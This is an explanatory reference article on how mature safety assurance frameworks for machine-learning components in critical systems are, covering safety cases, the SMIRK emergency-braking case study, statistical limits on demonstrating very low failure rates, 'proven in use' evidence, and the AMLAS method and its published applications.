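# The maturity of safety assurance frameworks for AI in critical systems

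## What an assurance framework is and how far one can be tested

A safety assurance framework is a method, standard or set of rules for establishing and judging justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers have long used such frameworks for aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and medical devices, where a failure can kill. Critical systems now also use artificial intelligence, often as machine-learning (ML) components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. An example is the software that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images. Universities, standards bodies and regulators have begun to write frameworks for such components. The maturity of these frameworks depends on how far people have tested them and whether the tests could have shown that they fail.

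*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines assurance as the process of justifying claims that a system will avoid certain harmful behaviours, or show them only very rarely. The justification must be strong enough that believing the claims is rational and later experience will very probably confirm them. A team can therefore build a safe system and still have no assurance, because it cannot show others why the system is safe.

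### A car that brakes for pedestrians

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues describe SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake that they built and tested in a driving simulator. Its radar tracks objects ahead of the car, and its software calculates the time to collision. When that time drops below four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a neural network, which determines whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network rejects images that are too unlike the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full force. The second network is a runtime monitor, a mechanism that checks during operation whether the system is still within the conditions its makers assumed.

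A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, and the SMIRK team identified two. The first is that the system might miss a pedestrian, with a high risk of death, though the driver can still brake. The second is that it might brake hard for a traffic cone. The team judged that this "ghost braking" can also kill, and that the driver has no chance to counteract it.

Reducing one hazard can increase the other. On images held back for verification, the detector alone missed pedestrians within 50 metres in 0.18% of images, but it produced 0.21 false detections per hundred images within 80 metres, twice the permitted rate. Switching on the monitor cut false detections to 0.015 per hundred images but raised misses to 3.2%, nearly eighteen times as many. Both figures then met the requirements (the limit for misses was 7%). The team had adapted its limits from earlier research on pedestrian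 detection, so meeting them is evidence of safety only if the limits were right.

All of this holds within an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For SMIRK, that means a rural road with clear markings, clear daylight, a car travelling at no more than 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The team makes no claims about dusk or two people walking together. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that a claim that an ML component is safe has meaning only for a given system, role in that system, environment and set of hazards.

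A safety case ties these pieces together. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For a braking system, the top claim might be that the car brakes for pedestrians, and only for them, within its operational design domain. The claims supporting it might be that the detector recognises a pedestrian in time, that it rejects other objects, and that the brakes respond fast enough. Each of these rests on further claims or on evidence such as test results and inspection records. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and context. The assumptions deserve as much attention as the evidence. For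 example, SMIRK's four-second rule assumes that car and pedestrian both keep a constant speed and direction.

A safety argument can hold for a component but not for the whole car. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK always recognised the person at the first possible moment, but the car still hit the person in two of them. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely slowed the car. Both runs counted as passes because the test only required the car to start braking. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, states the general rule that correctness is not sufficient for safety.

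### Why learned behaviour upsets older software assurance

Bloomfield and Rushby describe three checks to make on conventional software once engineers have established what the system must do to be safe. The specification must meet those requirements, the program must meet the specification, and anything in the program that does not derive from the requirements must be harmless. These checks suit the part of SMIRK that calculates time to collision, because someone can write down the formula in advance and a reviewer can compare the code with it.

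Nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so developers supply labelled examples instead. Paterson and colleagues explain that representative data sets therefore replace the detailed specification. A gap in the data is then a gap in the specification, and it is easy to overlook. For example, the catalogue of figures in SMIRK's simulator contained boys but no girls, and its only road workers were men.

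Comparing the program with its specification works no better. Training sets all of the roughly 7.5 million parameters in SMIRK's detector. A reviewer can learn from the code how many layers the network has and how they pass numbers along, but not whether it detects children, because the same code could run a detector that does or one that doesn't. Developers hope that a model that is right on its training examples will be right on similar ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method to guarantee this. They point to image classifiers whose output changes after alterations too small for a person to notice.

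Bloomfield and Rushby also recount how a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a woman walking with a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software then classified her as a vehicle, as "other", as a vehicle again and as a bicycle, and never established her path. They call the car's method of combining sensor data particularly poor. They add that better methods are now in use, but that nobody knows how to assure them.

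Testing alone cannot fill the gap where failures must be very rare, because it would take an infeasible number of tests. Researchers have responded in two ways. Paterson and colleagues build an argument about the learned component itself, based on its data, training and verification. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to put little trust in the component and surround it with simpler, conventionally engineered guards that can overrule it. Such a guard can keep a drone inside a fixed block of airspace, because ordinary navigation equipment can locate the drone. Guards help much less when a system must detect pedestrians, because a guard can only catch a missed pedestrian by detecting that person itself, which will probably require machine learning.

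### Methods, standards and regimes

Frameworks come in three kinds, which differ in what they can force people to do. The first is a method for building an argument, which guides a team in choosing what to claim and what evidence to collect. One example is AMLAS, the University of York's method for ML components, which the SMIRK team followed. A method of this kind cannot prevent a team from applying it badly.

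Technical standards give assessors requirements to check a product or process against. DO-178C covers airborne software. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electronics in cars, and ISO 21448 covers cars that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. Most concerns about a pedestrian detector fall under ISO 21448. UL 4600 covers autonomous products. Some standards prescribe activities in detail, while others set a goal and leave the developer to argue that the system meets it. *ACCESS* (2024) reports that certification is moving towards goal-based standards, which may demand more of whoever reads the argument. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (Holloway and Johnson, 2014) sketches experiments to test the claim that non-prescriptive standards require more competence from regulators.

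A regulatory regime adds an authority that can refuse permission, investigate, order repairs or withdraw a system from use. Regimes often incorporate standards. In 2013, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised that conformance with DO-178C is an acceptable way to show that airborne software complies with its regulations. This overlap makes it hard to tell what made a system safe. An aircraft's software may be safe because of the text of the standard, because officials enforce it or because the engineers would have done the work anyway. The same safety case can also be a working document under one regime and a formality under another. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

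### Is the system safe, and does the framework work?

Whether a particular system is safe is a separate question from whether following a particular framework reliably leads to safe systems and exposes unsafe ones, and a good answer to one can leave the other unanswered.

For example, suppose a maker of emergency brakes follows a poor framework, which requires high average accuracy but doesn't mention children. Its detector misses one child in five. In the first year, the fleet meets three children whom the drivers have not noticed. The chance that the brake works all three times, allowing the maker to report a year without failures, is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

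Suppose a careful maker has a safety case for the claim that its brake fails in no more than one encounter in a million, and the true rate is exactly that. Over a million encounters, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%, so a single accident would be consistent with the safety case. Three accidents would be harder to excuse, since the chance of three or more is about 8%. A single accident would also be harder to excuse if the framework's steps should have exposed its cause.

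Aviation has a regime designed to learn from such events. Airlines and manufacturers report incidents promptly, investigators look for causes, and the FAA can order corrections or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019–2020. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if the repairs are imperfect. The 737 MAX grounding may count as evidence that the regime corrects itself, but the same regime had certified the aircraft.

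Graydon and Holloway find little compelling evidence that software standards in general are effective overall. They argue that accepting software because it conforms to an unproven standard is an experiment, in which people learn only later whether the system was safe. Unless someone planned the collection of data, the experiment will not show whether the standard works either. They reject the usual defence of standards, which cites the good safety records of industries that use them, because developers' care could explain both their compliance and the safety of their systems. At a workshop they organised in 2014, several participants thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Many applications are also used too little to show how often rare failures occur, and assessors differ in how strictly they interpret a standard.

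Bloomfield and Rushby give the record more weight, and hold that it vindicates the way the industry assures and certifies commercial aircraft. The record is very strong evidence that the aircraft are safe, but much weaker evidence of which part of the process made them safe. For AI, one needs to know which part it was, because the checks at the centre of conventional software assurance do not work on learned components. A safety record achieved with conventional software therefore does not carry over to a system that nobody can check in the same way.

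The evidence that safety cases improve safety is also inconclusive, according to *Ethical Assurance* (2021). Citing work by Sujan and Habli, it explains that statistically meaningful data on the effect of safety cases are hard to obtain, and that industries make them so differently that nobody can isolate which element matters. Better record-keeping would help only up to a point. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) notes that nobody expects safety-critical software to fail in operation at all, so there may be almost nothing to measure.

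Graydon and Holloway list four senses in which a standard might "work". It might limit the uncertainty in a claim about safety, make particular mistakes less likely, raise the competence of developers (or keep out the incompetent), or give certifiers a means of demanding changes. Only the first bears directly on whether to put a system into use. Researchers must also decide whether to study the standard as written, the standard as people apply it, or a particular combination of techniques that developers use to meet it. The written text is by far the easiest to study, and Graydon and Kelly's *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* offers a method for judging from argument whether a standard suits its purpose. Studying the text this way can reveal gaps, but it cannot predict how a hurried team will apply the standard.

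### Five stages of trial

The following scale for how far a framework has come is this reference's own, and each case below closes with the stage reached.

1. Worked illustration. The framework's designers apply it to an example of their own choosing, as Paterson and colleagues do with a detector of road signs. This can show that the steps fit together.
2. Trial on a research system. A team builds something by following the framework and gathers real test results, but nobody's safety depends on it. SMIRK is at this stage, and Borg and colleagues stress that it must never go into a real vehicle.
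3. Use on a product. A company applies the framework to something that it sells or operates, under deadlines and with liability if things go wrong.
4. Review by an independent assessor or regulator. Someone outside the project examines the work and can find it wanting. SMIRK falls short here: engineers who had no part in developing the model led its verification, but their firm belonged to the same research consortium.
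5. Comparison of the framework's predictions with field outcomes. Someone sets what the safety case claimed against what happened in use, with the exposure on record, that is, the miles, hours, patients or decisions over which the events occurred.

The stages measure how severely people have tested a framework, and reaching a high stage does not make a system safe. A framework need not pass through the stages in order. For example, a regulator may approve a safety case before the first customer uses the product, and a company may sell thousands of units without counting how often its detector encountered a pedestrian.

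Stage 5 also needs a prediction that could turn out false, such as a bound on missed pedestrians per thousand encounters, rather than a general claim that "the car is acceptably safe". Where accidents are too rare to count, precursor events can be counted instead. These are near misses or violations of an assumption that could have led to harm but did not. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a supporting claim that a self-driving car keeps one metre away from pedestrians. If one car breaks this rule too often, its sensors may be faulty or dirty. If the whole fleet does, the fault probably lies in the design or the safety case, and the company can discover this before anyone gets hurt.

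## How much operation is needed to support a safety claim

When a safety case predicts a failure rate, people can check the prediction against the system's failures in operation, provided it has operated for long enough. Lower predicted rates take more operating time to check. The rates expected of aircraft and driverless cars take far more than anyone can accumulate before the system enters service.

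### Three divided by the failure rate

Take a system that has the same chance p of failing on every trial, and whose trials do not affect one another. A trial might be an hour of flight, a mile of driving or an encounter with a pedestrian. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim that the failure rate is below p, an assessor picks n so large that a system failing at rate p would probably have failed by then. If c is the required confidence, the chance of a lucky pass must be no more than 1 − c, which gives

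n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a system's probability of failure per trial is below p, it must complete ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) trials without a failure. For small p, this is about 3/p trials, or 4.6/p for 99% confidence. A brake maker who claims fewer than one failure in a million encounters therefore needs about three million encounters without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence.

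In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write that probably the most quoted requirement of this kind is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil aircraft. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. The requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a critical system that meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of a thousand aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

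The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives its starting point as the American fatality rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the test fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive such distances. By 2020 Waymo's cars had driven a little over 20 million miles. Claims about more frequent harms can be tested with less driving. RAND gives a rate of 78 injuries per 100 million miles for 2015, and by the same calculation fewer than four million miles without an injury would show that driverless cars'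 injury rate is no higher.

The 95% confidence level means that a car with a death rate exactly at the claimed limit would have only a 5% chance of passing, not that a car that passes is 95% likely to be safe enough. Many good cars would also fail the test. A car with half the permitted death rate would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would pass 74% of the time. Showing a modest improvement takes even more miles, because chance easily hides the difference between two similar rates. RAND estimated that showing a rate 20% better than that of human drivers would take about five billion miles, over which Zhao and colleagues would expect about 43 deaths.

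### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once every ten billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but they noted that budgets rarely allow for more than ten copies.

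One way engineers had hoped to avoid the wait was to repair each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

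Several teams can also write separate versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But the teams may make the same mistakes. If two versions actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Two pedestrian detectors trained on similar images may also make the same mistakes.

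Faster testing shortens the wait for a failure in systems that act rarely. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait shrinks to 1.3 years. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. Butler and Finelli disliked the only two options they saw for such systems, which were to relax the requirement or to stop trying to measure it.

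Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning, which starts with an observer's belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no view and sees a thousand hours without failure should give only even odds that the next thousand will pass without one, and the same holds for a billion hours and the next billion. Only someone who already had strong reasons to trust the system could claim that it will run without failure for much longer than it was tested.

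Such reasons are hard to find. If a development method has produced ten successes out of ten, an observer who started with no view should still estimate a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will fall short. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Combining the evidence strengthens the claim, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

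Some readers took this to mean that nobody could support a claim stronger than, say, one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini reject any fixed limit, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheap computing has moved the limit by letting engineers simulate very long tests. The remaining doubt is whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the results recognises a failure.

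### Starting from a partial belief

Bayesian calculation normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but no assessor has evidence for that much detail. When a test produces few or no failures, whatever the assessor assumed to fill the gaps can decide the result. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues extended to driverless cars, requires only that the assessor state a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a target ε. Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim that the rate is below a bound p.

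For a test without failures, this worst prior puts all its weight on two values. With probability θ, the car only just meets the target and has a failure rate of exactly ε. Otherwise its rate is just above p, so that it is unacceptable but as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable car. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

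Setting this equal to c and solving for n gives, for small rates,

n ≈ ln[((1 − θ)/θ) · (c/(1 − c))] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues use the human fatality rate for p and one hundredth of that rate for ε, and require 95% confidence. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets the target has θ = 0.9. The logarithm is then 0.747 and p − ε is 1.079 × 10⁻⁸, so the car must drive 69 million miles without a death. With θ = 0.1, the logarithm rises to 5.14 and the distance to 476 million miles. The other rows below use the same formula.

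| Prior confidence θ that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.8 | 144 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.95 | none |

An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no driving, because they have already assumed the conclusion. Starting at 80% instead of 90% doubles the distance required, although few people could say which of the two their evidence supports. The source of the 90% is therefore the first thing to check about the figure of 69 million miles. The 90% is confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. If the target were only twice as safe, the same confidence would require 137 million miles. However far the car drives, this partial belief can never support a claim stricter than ε.

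*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, explains what could justify θ. The assessor would start with the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and proved free of dangerous faults after long use. The assessor would lower that fraction if the data were doubtful, and could raise it after failure-free simulation. Zhao and colleagues see the best prospects where the learned components are backed up by a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. Such a subsystem is little help against missed pedestrians, so for that hazard θ would have to come from the track record of similar detectors. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting such statistics even for conventional software, such as how often a property that someone has "proved" turns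 out to be false. Zhao and colleagues say that the problem of supporting a strong enough prior is unsolved.

A single death greatly increases the mileage needed to support a claim. For a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, again with θ = 0.9, the formula gives 186 million miles if nobody dies. If one person dies, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the car needs 3.88 billion miles, about twenty times as many. Under the worst prior for this case, a car that meets the target is almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

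### What the calculations assume

Both the 3/p rule and the related conservative Bayesian method treat operation as a series of identical, independent trials with correctly recorded results. Real operation differs from this in several ways.

The statistical approach assumes a constant failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020. A program with a 16-bit counter may run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run. Advocates of the statistical approach reply that nobody knows when an input that causes a failure will arrive, so failures are random for practical purposes. This argument is stronger for a detector that judges each image separately than for a program with a counter,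 but it holds only while the mix of images stays the same.

Daniels and Tudor hold that any change to the software restarts the count of operating experience, unless someone can justify keeping the old data. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles a new version needs, given the assessor's confidence that it is no worse than the old one. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles and the company then releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse, B needs no miles of its own. At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than A needed. Zhao and colleagues also used growth models to forecast improvement from 528 occasions on which Waymo's test cars handed control to a human. They consider the forecasts useful for planning tests but not for safety claims, because the latest change may have broken the trend and the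 forecasts would not reflect this until the next failure.

*Representative conditions.* The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged car from one city to another. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it into a figure for another. A hundred million miles of empty motorway provide almost no evidence about pedestrians, so a claim about missed pedestrians needs a count of encounters with them, not just miles.

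Pooling a fleet's hours is safe only if the vehicles do not fail together. A thousand machines with a fault that appears only on leap day would accumulate 35 million hours without a failure between leap days. By the 3/p rule, that supports a claim of less than one failure in 11.7 million hours, yet all thousand would fail on the same day. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that if an assessor has some doubt about whether failures are independent, worst-case confidence first rises as the failure-free record grows, but eventually falls towards zero. This is because a long failure-free run may come from a long spell of easy conditions, so even an unreliable system can be fairly likely to produce one.

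The amount of operation needed also depends on how reliably failures are detected. If the records catch only half the failures, the system needs twice as many trials without a recorded failure, 6/p instead of 3/p. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian may never learn that the automatic brake had missed the person. Needless interventions are also hard to recognise. As Salako and Muhammad note, a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to use a model to estimate what would have happened without it.

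### "Proven in use" and the problem of updates

Some standards accept a record of past operation as evidence, under the name "proven in use". IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, offers guidance in an annex on applying this approach to existing software. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (Ladkin, 2015) says the annex recommends the approach particularly for operating systems, library modules and compilers. A developer who wants to reuse such a product can argue from its history of trouble-free use.

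The annex gives the operating history needed for each safety integrity level, the standard's grade of how dependable a safety function must be. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the figures, which mostly follow the 3/p rule at the strict end of each grade. At 95% confidence, continuously operating software needs three million failure-free hours for the lowest level and three billion for the highest. Software that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, needs 300,000 failure-free demands for the highest level, which a test laboratory might manage. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that statistical methods have been used successfully to assess software that protects British nuclear plants.

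Experts disagree about how far to trust the annex. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find its information sparse and sometimes misleading, although they support statistical evaluation. In a 2016 talk, Ladkin said that putting numbers into the annex's table does not work. In his view, a detailed log of all the relevant conditions, with no failures and no masked failures, does work. In aviation, DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data, on the grounds that the available methods did not give trustworthy results.

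Frequent updates weaken the argument further, because an operating history applies only to one software version on one kind of hardware. If 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day and receive new software every month, each version collects 300,000 hours before it is replaced. That is a tenth of what the annex requires for its lowest level, and no version would reach that level however long the fleet ran. To count hours from an earlier version, the company must show that the update did no harm. This is difficult for a retrained network, because nobody can read the effect of the change from its parameters.

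### Records that omit the type of failure

Assessors who try to be cautious can still be too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for one question may not be the worst case for another, and that reusing it always errs on the optimistic side. Salako and Muhammad found that operating records can also make assessments too optimistic.

They consider a monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by allowing a dangerous movement or by intervening needlessly, much as SMIRK could miss a pedestrian or brake for a traffic cone. A coarse log records only that the monitor failed, while a detailed log also records which way it failed.

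In one example, the assessor needs 95% confidence and starts out 90% confident that the monitor makes no more than 1.09 errors in ten billion decisions. The assessor also accepts that neither type of error can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵ decisions. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions in a row, enough to support a bound just above the target with 95% confidence, and then fails once. To restore the lost confidence, the worst-case analysis requires about ten billion more correct decisions with the coarse log and about ten trillion with the detailed log. At ten decisions a second, these would take 280,000 and 280 million hours of driving, respectively.

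The gap arises because a sceptic can make different assumptions under each log. With the coarse log, the sceptic compares a monitor that just meets the target with one just above the bound. The two make errors at almost the same rate, so one error barely distinguishes them, and by the paper's formulas confidence stays within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. If the log instead shows that the failure was a needless intervention, the sceptic can suppose that a good monitor almost never intervenes needlessly and that a bad monitor makes hardly any other error. A bad monitor is then about 100,000 times more likely than a good one to produce this failure, and confidence drops to roughly 0.02%.

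That supposition is extreme, and good evidence about how often reliable monitors make each type of error could rule it out. The coarse analysis cannot represent this supposition, so it does nothing to rule it out. If the assessor can set a lower bound only on the total error rate, and not on the rate of each type, the detailed analysis never restores the confidence, no matter how many correct decisions follow. The two logs give identical results until the first failure, so a company may not notice what its records lack until something goes wrong.

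Salako and Muhammad describe their targets as illustrative and have not worked out how a wrong decision by the monitor translates into accidents. They also restrict the results to the period between significant updates. For an assessor who has only a coarse log, they suggest running the detailed analysis for every way of dividing the failures between the two types and relying on the lowest resulting confidence.

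## AMLAS, a method for assuring machine-learning components

A new ML component has no operating record, so its developers need other grounds for believing it is safe. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for establishing those grounds from the component's requirements, data, training and tests. Researchers at the University of York published it as guidance in 2021, and Paterson and colleagues published the journal version in 2025.

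A team works through six stages alongside ordinary development. At each stage it produces documents or test results and uses them to fill in an argument pattern, a standard piece of safety argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. The completed patterns form the component's safety case. If a stage goes badly, the team returns to an earlier one, perhaps to collect more data.

| Stage | Activity | Main product | Claim it supports |
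|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements fall on the component | Requirements that would apply whatever technology the component used | The component meets these requirements in its defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into measurable properties of a model | Requirements for the model's performance and robustness | The translation preserves the intent of the original requirements |
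| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check data | Separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | Train and compare candidate models | A chosen model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The development approach was appropriate, and the model passes the internal tests |
| 5. Verification | Have independent testers examine the model | Verification results | The model meets its requirements on inputs that the developers never used |
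| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test it in place and plan monitoring | A log of assumptions and integration test results | The component still meets its requirements inside the system |

### The stop-sign example

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector that finds traffic signs in a driverless car's camera images. They concentrate on stop signs. If the detector misses one, the car may enter a junction at speed, and if it reports one that isn't there, the car may stop in front of the vehicle behind.

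The suggested way to decide how many misses are acceptable is to compare the car with a careful and competent human driver. This gives a permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles, which the team must convert into a requirement on the detector. The conversion depends on how many stop signs the car passes, how many images it takes of each and how much distance it needs to stop. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

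These figures are safe only if the rest of the car combines detections across frames sensibly. At 30 frames a second, a detector that barely met the second requirement would report a nonexistent sign about every three seconds, so the car must not brake because of a single frame. If the team averages the 95% figure over all signs, a detector could also pass while failing to detect one sign in twenty in any frame, and the car would drive straight past that sign.

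AMLAS assumes that a wider safety process has already identified the right requirements for the system. York's companion guidance for that process is SACE, the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also makes a safety argument for the whole system, not just its machine-learning components.

In the second stage, the team needs a score that engineers can use in training and testing. The example uses mean average precision, which combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how closely its boxes match the true positions. The score must be at least 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage.

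Paterson and colleagues warn that a single threshold can rarely represent safe performance, but their example relies on one. Because accurate boxes can make up for missed signs in a combined score, they want the team to show that a detector scoring 0.90 also meets the three original requirements. They sketch how to do this only for the position of the sign.

The third stage deals with four properties of the data, including relevance, accuracy and balance. Data are relevant if they resemble what the component will encounter in use. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not appear on British roads. Data are accurate if they are labelled correctly, so the team trains the people who draw boxes around the signs and checks samples of their work. Data are balanced if they contain enough examples of every type of sign. The team has too many speed limits and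 too few wildlife warnings, so it discards some of the speed limits and merges the wildlife warnings into one class.

Completeness is harder to achieve because the data should cover every combination of conditions that can occur together. The ranges in the example allow up to 1,728 combinations. The team finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.

In the fourth stage, the team chooses YOLO, a widely used object detector, and starts from a network that another project had trained for a driverless truck. The team trains many candidates, and several meet the requirements on the internal test data. It keeps the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections, and records the reasons for its choices.

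Independent testers then look for conditions in which the model fails. Their images over-represent difficult scenes, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. They can also try to prove mathematically that no small change to an image alters the model's answer, but such proofs do not yet scale to the networks that many industries use.

Fog is a particular problem for this car's sensors, so the testers test it separately. They use a tool called DeepCert to add artificial fog to the images, with its strength set by a parameter, ε. The detector's mean average precision falls as ε rises and drops below 0.90 when ε passes 0.5. If fog in normal operation never reaches that strength, the team can argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement.

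Paterson and colleagues offer the fog curve only as an illustration. A real team would have to find out what fog conditions on a road correspond to an ε of 0.5, and whether real fog affects the camera as the tool assumes. The test is meant to show that the detector is no worse in fog than a highly competent driver, so the team would also need to measure how well such drivers see stop signs in fog.

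The last stage starts when the team moves the model to the small computer in the car. That computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the network's parameters at lower precision to save space. This may make the detector less accurate, so the earlier results no longer describe the model in the car. The team must repeat the verification on that computer, and repeat the whole stage whenever it updates the component.

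### Published applications

The stop-sign detector is an imagined project, but teams have also used AMLAS on four systems that exist at least as prototypes.

The most independent trial of AMLAS used the pedestrian brake SMIRK. Borg and colleagues worked at Lund University, the research institute RISE and several Swedish engineering firms, and none belonged to the York group. The two simulated collisions that counted as passes show why assuring the component is not enough. Paterson and colleagues say that teams must combine AMLAS with guidance that covers the wider system.

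*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies all six AMLAS stages to software that looks for fires in images on board a small satellite. Processing images in orbit reduces the data the satellite has to send to the ground. The safety argument covers two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one. Murray Ireland, a co-author from the space company Craft Prospect, described the mission as simulated. York's ACTIONS project used AMLAS for on-board fire detection and for a second component that identifies burnt areas, according to its guidance *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*.

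The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Researchers at Imperial College London developed it as a proof of concept, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital. Doctors still debate the right balance between the two treatments, so it is difficult to define a safe recommendation. The first two stages of AMLAS were a significant challenge when Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied it to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define unsafe treatment scenarios together, work out how the system's advice could contribute to them, and turn the results into requirements and constraints on learning.

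Only the prostate-cancer tool was already in clinical use. It helps pathologists diagnose cancer from images of tissue, and regulators had approved it. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) argues that approval gives confidence in how a company developed a system, but that new hazards can arise from how a hospital uses it.

Paterson and colleagues report that this tool could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on the accompanying map. The designers had not identified this hazard, and its discovery led the team to reconsider the original hazard analysis. This is good evidence that assurance work after deployment can find hazards that the design stages missed, although one case cannot show how often that happens.

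| Application | Type of system | Who made the safety case | Stage of trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Research system | Swedish researchers and engineers, independent of AMLAS's authors | 2 |
| Wildfire alert | Research system for a simulated mission | Two AMLAS authors with industry partners | 2 |
| AI Clinician | Research system | Two AMLAS authors with clinicians and developers | 2 |
| Prostate-cancer tool | Approved product in clinical use | Two AMLAS authors with Clare Verrill of Oxford and others | 3 |

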